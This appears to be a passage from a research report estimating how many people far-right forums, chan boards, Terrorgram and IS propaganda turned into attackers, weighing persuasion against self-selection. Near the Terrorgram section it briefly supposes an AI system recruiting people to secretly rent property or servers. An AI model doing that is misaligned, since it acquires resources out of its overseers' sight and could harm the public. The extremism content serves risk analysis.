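More violent than non-violent users were dabblers, but with groups this small, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The two most active categories together contain 18 people from each group. Since half the people in the sample were violent, an investigator who watched only the heaviest posters would have found violent users at the same rate as one who picked people at random.

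Violent and non-violent users differed more in what they wrote than in how often they wrote. Scrivens, in *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism Among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, found that a larger proportion of the non-violent group's posts were ideological, and that this group also made more effort to push others towards violence. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* compared far-right users who went on to act offline with others who did not, and found a similar pattern. Users who talked about ideology or expressed hatred were less likely to have acted, while those who referred to violence, weapons or practical preparation were more likely to have done so.

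Scrivens and Chermak (2025) review this research in *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* and advise analysts to worry less about prolific posters and more about quiet ones. The evidence does not support advice that strong. In a study of 64 users by Scrivens, Wojciechowski and colleagues, *Examining the Persisting and Desisting Online Posting Behaviors*, the most active group was the 17 violent users who kept posting throughout. Scrivens and Chermak also write that non-violent users are more likely to keep posting, but in that sample 71% of violent users did so, compared with 63% of non-violent users.

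Beirich's profile of the killers gives the opposite impression, that they posted obsessively for years. Leshkevich, a member who killed his wife in 2008, had posted more than 5,000 times, Maynard almost 900 times and Ready 678 times, against a median of three for all posters. But these three men killed partners or former partners, and Beirich gives no totals for Breivik or Page. The article lists an increase or decrease in posting before the killing as a warning sign, but this would also fit a great many people who never hurt anyone, and the article has no comparison group to show how many.

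### Incubator or outlet?

Some researchers have described forums like Stormfront as places where people who arrive angry become lone attackers by talking to each other. The killers' histories are compatible with this. Almost all had been active on racist sites for more than 18 months, and Poplawski had moved from gun-rights forums to conspiracy sites before reaching Stormfront. Poplawski and Ready both logged in within hours of killing.

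The same histories also fit people who were already committed and went looking for others who shared their views. Page was a longtime racist skinhead, and Beirich found that every killer had taken part in public racist activity, such as protests or concerts. Like most IS recruits, they had contact with the movement offline as well as online.

If the forum radicalised its users, they should have become more involved over time. Scrivens and Chermak report that, of 64 users, about half became less active instead, although two-thirds kept posting. Across the whole forum, the share of posts that combined a racial slur, profanity and a negative tone rose from 16% in the early years to about 26% between 2009 and 2011, then fell to 23%. Users may have grown more extreme, or more extreme people may have joined. Those who stopped posting may have lost interest, moved to another site or become active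 offline, and it is not possible to tell which from their posts.

The other reading is that the forum let people talk about violence instead of committing it. *The Culture of Violent Talk* (Simi and Windisch, 2020) draws on interviews with 56 American white supremacists and long stays in activists' homes. Talking about violence gave activists a sense of doing something, let them prove their loyalty to the movement, and sometimes merely kept a conversation going. Simi and Windisch conclude that such talk can substitute for violence but can also normalize it and make it more likely, and that its effect is indeterminate.

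Violent users had reason to post more quietly even if the outlet theory is wrong, because people who commit crimes have more to fear from the police and Stormfront's rules banned violent threats. Their quieter posting therefore seems to offer only limited support for the theory. The missing dates also leave open the possibility that some of them committed their violence before they joined. A proper test would follow the same people before and after they started posting and compare them with similar people who never posted.

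The forum could also have encouraged violence in people who read it but never posted. Scrivens and Chermak suggest that non-violent ideologues supply ideas that others act on. If so, posting could give the writer an outlet while inciting readers to violence, and comparing violent with non-violent posters would miss the effect on people who only read.

Some attacks increased activity on the forum. In the 24 hours after Breivik's attacks, 4,481 members were online, a record at the time of Beirich's article. De Kock and Hovy examined 36 events between 2018 and 2024, mostly far-right or misogynist attacks, and found a significant response to nine on Stormfront and to nine on a mainstream news forum. A surge of posts after an attack is therefore weak evidence of enthusiasm for it. The largest rise on Stormfront, 41% more people posting per day, followed a shooting in Oakland four days after the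 murder of George Floyd, and the protests over his murder probably explain much of the rise.

### The forum's decline

Stormfront was shrinking well before any company acted against it. Posting peaked between 2007 and 2009, around Barack Obama's election, and new registrations then fell steadily. The average user was 31 in 2001 and 42 in 2016, according to *Fighting for Masculine Hegemony*. In July 2016 a newer neo-Nazi site overtook it in traffic, and other users moved to chan boards and Telegram. In August 2017, after the white-nationalist rally in Charlottesville, the company that managed its domain name took the forum offline for about a month.

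*FASCIST-O-METER* (2025) found Stormfront still open in January 2025. The site's counters showed more than 300,000 users and 14 million posts, but fewer than 1,800 accounts had posted between January and November 2024. By 2026 the site had stopped responding.

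## How many attackers came from chan boards and Terrorgram?

Some of the far-right users who left Stormfront moved to anonymous image boards and Telegram, and attackers soon emerged from both. In 2019, three killers announced their attacks on 8chan, and two more used similar boards later that year. US prosecutors link another three attacks and four plots or attempts to Terrorgram. But these audiences are even harder to count than Stormfront's.

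### Boards without usernames

On an image board, or "chan", people post pictures and short comments without creating an account. The first boards opened in Japan in 1999 and 2001, and 4chan brought the format to other countries in 2003, according to *The 'tarrant effect'* (Baele, Brace and Coan, 2020). 8chan opened in 2013 as an alternative with almost no moderation, and its politics board became a meeting place for right-wing extremists. The site closed in August 2019, shortly after a gunman used it to announce his attack in El Paso, Texas, which killed 23 people.

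Baele and colleagues collected 435,697 posts that users of the politics board made between September 2017 and August 2019. They could not tell how many people wrote them, because nothing distinguishes one anonymous user from another. Three attackers is one for every 145,000 posts. If the average user posted ten times, there were about 44,000 users and the yield was 69 attackers per million. If the average was 100 posts, there were about 4,400 users and the yield was almost 700 per million. Stormfront's yield was 31 to 62 killers per million people who had ever posted, though over five years.

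Both figures for 8chan are probably too high as estimates for everyone who used the board, because they leave out people who only read it. One of the three attackers wrote that he had mostly just read the board for a year and a half. Counting any posts missing from the collection would also lower the yield.

Announcing an attack on a board also doesn't show that the board radicalised the attacker. Baele and colleagues could not establish whether the three attackers had been regular users, or for how long. Users of another board circulated a video by the man who attacked Hanau, Germany, in February 2020, but this doesn't show that he was interested in the board.

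### How many people saw the Christchurch video?

On 15 March 2019 Brenton Tarrant, an Australian, killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He broadcast the attack live on Facebook and had posted a link to the broadcast on 8chan beforehand. The researcher Graham Macklin described the live broadcast as unique among far-right attacks (CTC Sentinel, 2019).

Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, published the company's figures within days. The table gives the counts from his *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*.

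| What Facebook counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Views during the live broadcast | under 200 |
| All views of the original before Facebook removed it | about 4,000 |
| Copies blocked during upload in the first 24 hours | over 1.2 million |
| Copies removed after posting in the first 24 hours | about 300,000 |
| Visually distinct versions of the video | over 800 |

Very few people saw the original, and none of them reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before Facebook knew about the video, an 8chan user posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, and Rosen believes it spread more widely from there.

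The two counts of copies add up to 1.5 million, the total used in NDTV's *A Group Helped Spread New Zealand Massacre Video To Millions*. That total counts uploads rather than viewers, and four-fifths of those copies never appeared on Facebook. Rosen doesn't say how many views the other 300,000 had. Ten views each before removal would make 3 million views, and 100 each would make 30 million. Both figures leave out views on other websites and television channels, and include repeat views by people who watched several copies. A survey like those on the IS hostage videos would give a better estimate, but none seems to have asked a representative sample about this video.

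As with the hostage videos, many viewers were not potential recruits. Rosen lists people who shared the video to promote the killer, people who were curious, and people who wanted to condemn the violence. He also contrasts the video with official IS propaganda, which he says mainstream media do not rebroadcast. That claim is hard to reconcile with the hostage videos, since many Americans had seen parts of them on television news.

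### Attackers who cited Christchurch

*The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism* (Kupper, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) examined the writings, online posts and recordings of ten far-right attackers, from Anders Breivik in 2011 to the gunman in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. Six of the ten carried out their attacks after Tarrant's in Christchurch, and all six referred to him.

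| Attack | Deaths | Evidence of a link to Christchurch |
|---|---|---|
| Synagogue in Poway, California, April 2019 | 1 | Named Tarrant 11 times and called him a catalyst |
| Supermarket in El Paso, Texas, August 2019 | 23 | Began his statement by supporting Tarrant and Tarrant's own statement |
| Mosque in Bærum, Norway, August 2019 | 1 | Told investigators that Tarrant had directly inspired him |
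| Synagogue in Halle, Germany, October 2019 | 2 | Thanked Tarrant in a text he did not publish |
| School in Eslöv, Sweden, August 2021 | 0 | Quoted Tarrant and left a letter honouring him and Breivik |
| Supermarket in Buffalo, New York, May 2022 | 10 | Copied much of his statement from Tarrant's |

The evidence that Christchurch influenced an attack's timing is strongest for Bærum. The attacker there had reportedly watched Tarrant's video but decided to act only after reading his statement, eight days before the attack. The Poway attacker struck six weeks after Christchurch and wrote that Tarrant had shown him it could be done. The Buffalo attacker copied Tarrant the most, but said he had become serious only in January 2022, almost three years after Christchurch. The El Paso attacker expressed support for Tarrant but might have attacked without his example.

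All six also had a reason to name Tarrant even if something else had motivated them. Kupper and colleagues argue that these statements signal membership of an online community, and Tarrant was the person that community admired most. Someone who wanted the same admiration would gain by mentioning him.

Dividing the six attackers by 3 million views gives a yield of two per million, and dividing by 30 million gives 0.2 per million. These figures are very rough because they compare three years of attacks with one day of views on one platform. It is also unclear whether all six watched the video, and the Bærum attacker seems to have responded more to the text. A yield of 1,500 per million, based on the original's 4,000 views, would be meaningless because nothing suggests that the later attackers saw it before Facebook removed it.

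### How researchers measured copying

Kupper and colleagues distinguish contagion from copycat effects. Contagion is a rise in attacks for several weeks after a widely publicised one, after which the rate returns to normal. A copycat effect can last for years and involves imitating the attacker as well as the attack. To find copying, they looked for the names of earlier attackers, quotations and borrowed layouts. Five of the attackers wrote mock interviews with themselves, and the researchers also looked for similar questions in these.

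Of the 67 questions in the Buffalo attacker's interview, 49 were identical to Tarrant's and 17 had only minor changes. The Anti-Defamation League found that 23% of his writing matched Tarrant's word for word.

Other links are much weaker. Kupper and colleagues conclude that Tarrant used Breivik's text as a template, but Tarrant copied none of Breivik's questions directly, and only six of his 87 were similar in content. The Halle attacker's identical questions included "Who are you?", which could appear in almost any interview. A school shooter in Finland had also used the format in 2007, before Breivik. Several later attackers named Breivik, but his influence on how they operated was limited.

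Kupper and colleagues chose attacks that seemed connected, so their sample cannot show how common copying is. To estimate that, they would have needed to include far-right attackers who mentioned no earlier attacker.

Counting references can also exaggerate the influence of earlier attackers. The study describes at least 20 cases in which one of the ten attackers named, quoted or kept material about an earlier one, but only seven of the ten did so. The Buffalo attacker accounts for seven of the cases, partly because he copied a list of names from Tarrant and added to it. Crediting each earlier attacker with everyone who mentioned him would count the same people several times, as happened with the follower links in the Twitter census.

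### Can one attack matter more than the average?

A conversion yield counts every attacker equally, but attackers differ enormously in how many people they kill and how many others they inspire. Breivik caused most of the deaths on the SPLC's list for Stormfront. Tarrant seems to have been just as unusual in his influence. All six later attackers in the sample referred to him, and no more than three of them seem to have referred to any other attacker.

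A distribution like this is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total, so small samples are misleading. Suppose that 99 of 100 attacks prompt no others and one prompts six, for an average of 0.06. An analyst who studied a random sample of 20 would have an 80% chance of missing the attack that prompted six and concluding that attacks never prompt others. If the sample included that attack, the analyst would estimate an average of 0.3, five times the true average.

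Activity on 8chan was similarly uneven. Baele and colleagues found that the shootings in Pittsburgh, Christchurch, Poway and El Paso had different and sometimes opposite effects on discussion there, with Christchurch having a considerable and lasting effect. *Violence begetting violence*, an analysis of 4chan and 8chan, found that many posts referred to earlier attacks and that users often encouraged each other to violence. Both studies measured what people wrote, which is not a reliable guide to how many would attack.

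The dates of the attacks provide a weak test of contagion. Four of the six came within a year of Christchurch. If six attacks had been scattered at random over the 41 months between Christchurch and the publication of the study by Kupper and colleagues, four or more would have fallen in the first year about one time in 15. This suggests contagion, but 8chan's closure and the pandemic could also explain why fewer attacks came later.

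The Bærum attacker named the El Paso attacker in his announcement, which suggests a connection between the two attacks. Their timing, only a week apart, is weaker evidence of contagion, because four attacks scattered at random over a year would include two that close together about one time in five.

The attackers also shared other influences. They generally believed in the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants, and several used the same boards. The wave of far-right shootings, the ideology and the practice of announcing attacks online all predated Tarrant's attack in Christchurch. In October 2018, a man killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh after announcing his attack on a social network.

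Some of the six would therefore probably have attacked anyway, perhaps at a different time or place. If a third of them would not have attacked without Christchurch, it caused two further attacks. That would be a large effect for one event, and a yield that counts Tarrant as only one attacker leaves it out.

However, most attacks cannot have had this effect. If each attack prompted more than one other on average, the number of attacks would keep growing. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) found only three incidents motivated by white supremacy in 2025. Some incidents with an unclear motive may belong in this category, but there is no sign of such growth.

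A forecast of AI recruitment therefore needs to cover the worst plausible case as well as the average. But copycat attacks depend on publicity. An AI system recruiting people to rent property or servers unnoticed would gain nothing from famous attacks, and the extra police attention might make that recruitment harder.

### Terrorgram's attackers and plotters

Terrorgram's channels honoured past attackers as "saints". A group within the network, the Terrorgram Collective, produced propaganda urging readers to commit new attacks. Courthouse News reported that Dallas Humber of California and Matthew Allison of Idaho joined in 2019 and had become leaders by 2022, after a previous leader was arrested. Prosecutors said the two wanted to start a race war and hasten the collapse of the government, an approach known as accelerationism.

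In September 2024 the authorities arrested both on a 15-count indictment that included charges of soliciting both hate crimes and the murder of federal officials, according to the Justice Department's *Leaders of Transnational Terrorist Group Charged with Soliciting Hate Crimes*. The State Department designated the collective a terrorist group in January 2025, the Anti-Defamation League notes. Humber later pleaded guilty, and in December 2025 a judge sentenced her to 30 years in prison.

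The Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* lists the cases it connects with the group.

| Place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bratislava, Slovakia | Shooting at an LGBT bar | 2 |
| Aracruz, Brazil | Shootings at two schools | 4 |
| Eskişehir, Turkey | Stabbing of five people outside a mosque | 0 |
| New Jersey | Plot against an energy facility | |
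| Tennessee | Plot against an energy facility | |
| Wisconsin | Plot to murder two people, as part of a plan to assassinate a federal official | |
| Australia | Attempt to assassinate an official | |

When prosecutors unsealed the indictment in 2024, Courthouse News reported that the group was linked to at least two attacks abroad and one attempted bombing in New Jersey. By Humber's sentencing, the list had grown to seven cases. Either more people had acted after reading the group's material or investigators had found connections they missed earlier, so there may be more cases.

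The Justice Department describes these people as "inspired and guided" by Humber and the collective. That description could cover both people who exchanged messages with the leaders and people who had only read their propaganda. Humber's guilty plea establishes that she solicited attacks, but not what each attacker would have done without her.

The sentencing announcement gives no figure for Terrorgram's audience. Adding up the subscribers of every channel would count many people more than once, as with Twitter followers. The table shows how the yield changes with the assumed number of separate readers, counting each case as one person.

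| Assumed readers | Three attackers, per million | All seven cases, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 70 |

With 100,000 readers, the yield would be close to that of Stormfront's posters, and with 10,000 it would be roughly ten times as high. A high yield would be unsurprising among people who chose to follow channels devoted to terrorism. Like Stormfront's rates, these yields would be a poor forecast for an AI system talking to the general public.

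### Networks that target children

The FBI now puts many cases in a newer category, nihilistic violent extremism, which covers violence driven by hatred of society and a wish to destabilise it. The best-known network, 764, consists of many small online groups that coerce children into harming themselves or taking part in their own sexual exploitation. Most victims are between 10 and 17. Some offenders are young too, and an FBI official quoted by The Washington Times (2026) called them "juvenile predators".

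Official counts have risen quickly but do not all measure the same thing. In September 2025 the FBI's director told senators that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations and that nihilistic extremism made up "a large chunk" of them, according to *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (Phillips, 2025). *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (NCITE, 2025) reports more than 350 investigations connected with 764 and other nihilistic groups in December 2025. By November 2026 the FBI had more than 1,474 pending nihilistic extremism cases, according to coverage of a congressional hearing by the Indian news agency IANS (2026).

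The fourfold increase between the last two figures, in less than a year, is probably partly due to the figure of 350 covering a narrower set of cases. The FBI put the rise during 2026 at about 85%, and if that refers to pending cases, there were already around 800 at the start of the year. Part of the increase may also come from investigators looking harder, since the FBI has created a dedicated unit for these networks.

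Far fewer people plotted or carried out an attack. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 16 incidents linked to nihilistic violence in the United States in 2025. These made up 22% of all the plots and attacks in its review, a larger share than any ideology accounted for. The true number could be higher, because about half of all the incidents had an unknown or unclear motive. The 16 incidents amount to about one for every 50 of the roughly 800 cases, though some of the people behind them may never have been under investigation.

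Courts have imposed very long sentences, including a record 77 years for one member of 764 in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison*. NCITE notes that Canada was the first country to designate 764 a terrorist entity, and that American prosecutors have fewer charges available without a similar designation.

Nobody knows how many children these networks contacted, so their conversion yield can't be calculated. NCITE reports estimates of thousands of victims worldwide, but these cover only people the networks had already harmed, not everyone exposed. Mass propaganda also seems to matter less here than private contact and blackmail, so a yield based on how many people saw a video would be a poor guide to what a recruiter could achieve by coercion.

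Members of these networks do not necessarily share a cause. The FBI says some take part for sexual gratification, social status or a sense of belonging. An AI system with no ideology to offer would lack one of IS's main advantages, but these cases show that some people will cause serious harm for a group without believing in what it stands for.

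## Does propaganda persuade people, or find those already inclined?

Every yield given so far counts people who saw propaganda and then acted, including those who would have acted anyway. Suppose ten million people watch a group's videos and 100 of them go on to act. This yield could arise in at least three ways.

| What happened | Would have acted without the videos | Observed yield, per million | Attributable yield, per million |
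|---|---|---|---|
| The videos converted one viewer in 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The 100 were sympathisers, and the videos tipped half of them into acting | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| The 100 had already decided to act and went looking for the videos | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The difference matters to anyone who applies the yield to a new audience. With another ten million viewers who had not looked for its videos, the group could expect about 100 more recruits if the videos persuade people, but none if they only attract people who have already decided to join.

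In all three cases, the people who watched the videos would be more radical than those who didn't, so a one-off survey cannot tell the cases apart. A randomised experiment can, because chance decides who watches.

Where researchers cannot assign exposure, they look for something unrelated to sympathy that affected who received the propaganda, such as a hill that blocked a radio signal. They often then use a method called difference-in-differences:

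effect = change among people exposed − change among people not exposed

If support for a group rises from 20% to 26% among people who could hear its radio station, and from 10% to 13% among people who could not, the station's estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. The first group's higher starting level, which may reflect self-selection, does not affect the estimate. The method fails if support in the two groups would have changed by different amounts even without the broadcasts.

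Longitudinal studies, which question the same people several times, can show whether exposure came before radical views. They are weaker evidence than experiments because something else, such as a new friend in the movement, could have caused both.

### Why surveys find stronger links than experiments

The 2022 review by Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes*, pooled four experiments (3,196 participants in 12 samples) separately from 49 observational studies, most of them surveys. It reports the experimental results as g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. It reports the observational results as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things go together.

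The last column of the table puts both on one scale. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen exposed person is more radical than a randomly chosen unexposed one, which would be 50% if exposure and radicalism were unrelated. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve and, for the surveys, that the exposed and unexposed groups are the same size.

| Evidence | Outcome | Pooled result (95% interval) | Chance that the exposed person is more radical |
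|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments, one exposure | Attitudes | g = 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 52% |
| Came across radical content online | Attitudes | r = 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 64% |
| Came across radical content online | Behaviour | r = 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) | 63% |
| Sought out or engaged with radical content online | Behaviour | r = 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) | 66% |

The experimental interval includes zero, so the experiments are consistent with no effect. The survey correlations are clearly above zero but modest. A correlation of 0.24 means that exposure accounts for about 6% of the variation in attitudes.

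The results for behaviour come from only four or five studies, and they depend on what counts as behaviour. The correlation between coming across radical content and behaviour was 0.32 in studies that asked respondents about their own political violence, but 0.13 in studies that compared terrorists with other people. The second group of studies measures the outcome closest to a conversion yield.

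Self-selection alone could produce correlations of this size. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people already sympathise with a movement, and 40 of them have watched its videos, compared with 108 of the other 900. The correlation between watching and sympathising is then 0.24, even if no video changed anyone's mind. In that case, an experiment with the same videos would show no effect.

Other results in the review suggest that some of the correlation comes from the kind of people who watch. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite evidence that people with low self-control, a known risk factor for radicalisation, are more likely to encounter radical content. For general use of news and violent media, the correlation with radical attitudes was 0.11 in studies that did not adjust for other characteristics and zero in studies that did. Memory may also inflate the correlations, since people who care about a cause are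 more likely to remember seeing its material.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of propaganda. American University's *Face-to-Face Propaganda Is Most Effective to Influence Public Sympathy to ISIS* (2021) reported that sympathy for IS was more strongly linked to in-person propaganda than to media propaganda. That fits the evidence that recruits usually knew other extremists, but people who go to hear a recruiter speak were probably also more sympathetic to begin with than people who see a video.

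However, the gap between the experiments and the surveys does not prove self-selection, because they measured different things. Only one of the four experiments showed participants real IS propaganda, a video of about six minutes. The others used news stories, political messages with violent language, clips from action films or footage of protests. All of them tested a single exposure, while survey respondents may have watched such material for years. (The sample that watched the IS video was one of four that together showed a slightly negative effect, g = −0.10.)

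An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If a video moved 1% of viewers by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations. No experiment with 3,196 people could detect so small a change in the average, yet a strong effect on 1% of viewers would be more than enough to produce a yield of ten per million.

Persuasion and self-selection can also reinforce each other. Someone with a slight interest in a cause looks for its material, becomes more interested and looks for more. Media researchers call this a reinforcing spiral. Detecting one requires following people over time, which only two of the 49 observational studies did.

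Newer surveys have not established whether exposure or inclination comes first. Den Elzen, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Violent Radicalization and Conspiracy Belief in Dutch Youth Aged 16–25*, asked 2,297 young people about violent behaviour as well as attitudes and intentions, but they questioned them only once and studied their beliefs rather than what they had seen. *Understanding Unrest*, another Dutch study, notes that little research has examined whether exposure to misinformation is related to radicalisation.

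### Islamic State's followers on Twitter

*Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns* (Mitts, Phillips and Walter, 2022) is the largest study of reactions to real propaganda. It covered about 26,000 IS messages and more than 200,000 followers over two years, according to Columbia Magazine's *How ISIS Really Recruits its Members*.

*Essays on Extremist Media Strategies and Radicalization* (Phillips, 2022) describes how the researchers searched Twitter for posts that shared official IS videos and audio recordings in 2015 and 2016. For each post, they compared IS followers who followed the account that posted it with IS followers who did not. They matched the two groups on how much sympathy for IS each had expressed in the previous week, then used difference-in-differences to compare what the groups tweeted the day before and the day after the post. A machine-learning model trained on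 30,000 hand-labelled tweets classified more than five million others as pro-IS or not.

Before the material appeared, pro-IS posting in the two groups followed the same trend. Afterwards, it rose by about 2.5% among users who followed the sharing account and stayed level among the others. The size and direction of the change depended on the theme:

| Theme of the material | Change in pro-IS posting within a day |
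|---|---|
| All material | up about 2.5% |
| Material benefits of life under IS | up about 9% |
| Grievances | up about 11% |
| Comradeship among fighters | up over 13% |
| Violence | down |

Because the groups started with similar levels of sympathy, simple self-selection does not easily explain these changes. This is reasonable evidence that some propaganda made existing followers more vocal. But everyone in the study already followed IS accounts, so the study cannot show how the material would affect someone with no prior interest.

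The researchers also did not know who watched the propaganda. They counted users as exposed if they followed an account that shared it. Someone who commented approvingly on a new release would also have added to the count of pro-IS posts, even if their opinion had not changed. The difference between the groups mostly disappeared after February 2016, when Twitter began showing users posts that their contacts had engaged with. Phillips suggests that the comparison group had started seeing the propaganda too. If so, the main result comes largely from the first 13 months of the study.

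A rise of a few per cent in posting over one day is also very different from a decision to travel or attack. The study was not designed to explain what leads people to violence.

### Videos and radio in Afghanistan

*Terrorist Propaganda* (Child, Gehring and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had not chosen to follow IS. It used quarterly surveys that NATO commissioned in Afghanistan, in which 130,249 people rated how good or bad the arrival of IS would be for the country, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The average rating was 1.44.

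They compared these answers with the number of IS videos released worldwide in the months before each interview. Their collection of 3,375 videos covered 2014 to 2018. They left out those filmed in Afghanistan, because local events could have influenced both the videos and public opinion. They divided the rest into violent videos and videos that presented IS as a capable government, for example by showing it distributing food.

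Support for IS fell by about 0.06 standard deviations when the number of violent videos doubled, and rose by about 0.01 when the number of governance videos doubled. Both changes are tiny, at about 0.05 and 0.01 points on the five-point scale.

This design avoids self-selection, because an Afghan villager's opinions had no influence on when IS released a video. But it doesn't measure who saw the videos. Two people interviewed on the same day count as equally exposed, even if only one had internet access. The comparison is between dates, so the 130,249 interviews provide much less evidence than they appear to, and anything else that changed at the same time could distort the results. Child and colleagues adjusted for IS's territory and attacks, which removes only part of this problem.

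Their second test used an IS radio transmitter built in late 2015 in the eastern province of Nangarhar. They calculated from the terrain which districts its signal could reach, then compared opinions inside and outside its range before and after it was built. People within range became much more likely to have heard of IS broadcasts in their area, which suggests the calculation was roughly right.

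The broadcasts encouraged violence and attacked both the government and the Taliban. In the first half of 2016, they seem to have turned people against the Taliban without changing opinions of IS. In surveys from 2017 and early 2018, people within range were less favourable to IS than those outside it, and felt less safe. This later result is harder to attribute to the radio, because the transmitter had stopped working by May 2017. People in its range still reported more awareness of IS broadcasts, so the effect may have lasted or other transmitters may have been operating. But fighting in the same districts could also have changed opinions in ways that the adjustments missed.

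### Interviews with far-right activists

For the far right, the best recent evidence comes from randomised experiments. In *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, Bolet and Foos (2025) randomly assigned 5,062 Australian and 5,482 British adults to hear a short audio recording of either a weather report or a real television interview with an activist, Blair Cottrell in Australia or Tommy Robinson in Britain.

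When the journalist did not challenge the activist, hearing the interview raised agreement with his statements by three to five percentage points. This was an increase of 0.16 standard deviations in Australia and 0.18 in Britain, about twice the pooled effect in the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues. Hearing the interview also raised people's estimates of how many of their fellow citizens agreed, by two to three points in Australia and six in Britain.

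Some of the British participants heard a version that included the journalist's challenges. They agreed with Robinson's statements no more than the weather-report group did, but their estimates of how much of the public agreed with him were still slightly higher.

Participants were randomly assigned, so self-selection cannot explain these differences. Bolet and Foos also checked whether the interviews affected only people with authoritarian attitudes. The effect looked somewhat stronger among them, but the difference was not statistically significant, and liberal participants did not move in the opposite direction. The British participants mostly recognised Robinson as a far-right figure, and the interview made them think less of him, but it still raised their agreement with what he said.

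So a few minutes of far-right speech can persuade people who did not seek it out. But the statements were about immigration, crime and Islam, and none asked people to support violence. Bolet and Foos measured agreement immediately afterwards, so the effect might have faded within days.

Other recent experiments have found weaker effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with real YouTube videos on political issues. It concludes that extreme content from recommendation systems has limited radicalising influence, if any. The videos were about policy and not terrorist propaganda, so this result doesn't contradict the findings on IS.

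A systematic review of the effects of far-right propaganda may help settle the matter. Its protocol, *Understanding the Content, Context, and Impact of Far‐Right Extremist Propaganda Disseminated Online*, describes a plan to assess effects on action separately from effects on opinion.

### Can brutality reduce support and still bring in recruits?

The Twitter and Afghan studies used very different methods and populations, but in both, violent material lowered support for IS and material about benefits or government raised it. On Twitter, themes that normally raised support no longer did so when the same video contained a lot of violence. Followers who had already seen many brutal videos also responded less to later, non-violent ones.

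Average support is a poor measure of recruitment, so this doesn't show that brutality was a mistake. The quarter of Twitter followers who had expressed the most sympathy for IS posted more in its favour after violent videos, while more moderate followers posted less. A video that put off 10,000 mild sympathisers and moved one committed supporter to act would lower average support and raise the conversion yield.

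Phillips considers whether IS used violent videos to identify its most zealous followers, the ones most likely to join. If so, the videos worked partly by picking out people who were already inclined to join. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study measured what followers wrote and had no record of who joined.

Brutality may also have served other purposes. In Afghanistan, violent videos made people feel less safe when travelling and reduced their confidence in the government and the Taliban, both enemies of IS. A group that wants to frighten the public or weaken its rivals may accept some loss of popularity.

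### Why no trial has measured violence

Researchers cannot ethically try to turn people into terrorists, so their experiments measure only attitudes or harmless actions. Attitudes are a poor guide to who will act. Bolet and Foos explained the study to participants and corrected misleading claims as soon as participants had answered the questions. This was responsible, but it meant the researchers could not measure lasting effects.

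Even without ethical limits, a trial would need too many people to be practical. Suppose 10 people per million would act without seeing any propaganda and 20 per million would act after seeing it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that doubling would need about 2.4 million people in each group. The YouTube researchers believe their much smaller samples were already close to the most people anyone can recruit for such time-consuming studies.

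Natural experiments can measure violence because researchers study exposure that has already happened. Child and colleagues cite several which found that radio broadcasts worsened the Rwandan genocide, that Nazi radio helped the party recruit members, and that anti-refugee posts by the far-right AfD led to hate crimes in Germany. Other researchers have found that radio messages persuaded rebel fighters to defect.

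These studies are the best evidence that propaganda can cause people to act. But most of the propaganda came from governments or large political parties, and in Rwanda people could join violence already under way around them. The effects may differ in size for someone who watches an IS video alone in Britain.

There is some evidence that IS propaganda affects whom attackers target. *Sticks and Stones?* connects the group's statements with later violence and suggests that naming particular military enemies may direct attackers towards them. Such an effect would change whom people attack without necessarily changing how many attack, so a conversion yield would not measure it.

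### How much of the yield could propaganda have caused?

Dividing the attributable yield by the observed yield gives the attributable share:

attributable share = 1 − (rate of acting without exposure ÷ rate with exposure)

If exposure doubles the rate, the attributable share is 50%. The table converts results from the 2022 review into attributable shares, using standard formulas to turn g and r into odds ratios. For rare acts, an odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio between the rates with and without exposure.

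| Result, treated as entirely causal | How many times as likely exposed people are to act | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, bottom of the interval (g = −0.03) | just under 1 | none |
| Experiments, pooled result (g = 0.08) | 1.2 | 14% |
| Experiments, top of the interval (g = 0.19) | 1.4 | 29% |
| Terrorists compared with others (r = 0.13) | 1.6 | 38% |
| All behavioural studies of people who came across content (r = 0.23) | 2.4 | 58% |
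| Self-reported political violence (r = 0.32) | 3.4 | 71% |

The figures in the experimental rows are based on the assumption that actions change in the same proportion as attitudes, which nobody has shown. These figures could easily be too low for people who watch propaganda for months. The figures in the other rows are based on the assumption that self-selection played no part, so they are probably too high, although the 38% could be too low if terrorists made up a small part of the samples.

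The evidence is therefore consistent with a share anywhere from zero to about 70%, or higher given the uncertainty around the highest correlation. Zero seems unlikely because propaganda has changed behaviour in other settings and changed what IS's followers posted. A share of 70% also seems unlikely because it would require almost all of the correlation to be causal, and there are strong reasons to expect self-selection.

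It seems reasonable to assume that 10% to 50% of recruits who saw propaganda would not have joined without it, but this range is a judgement and no study has measured it. If nearly all of the 850 Britons who joined IS had seen some of its propaganda, between 85 and 425 of them would not have joined without it. That is an attributable yield of about one to seven per million of Britain's population, compared with an observed yield of 13 per million.

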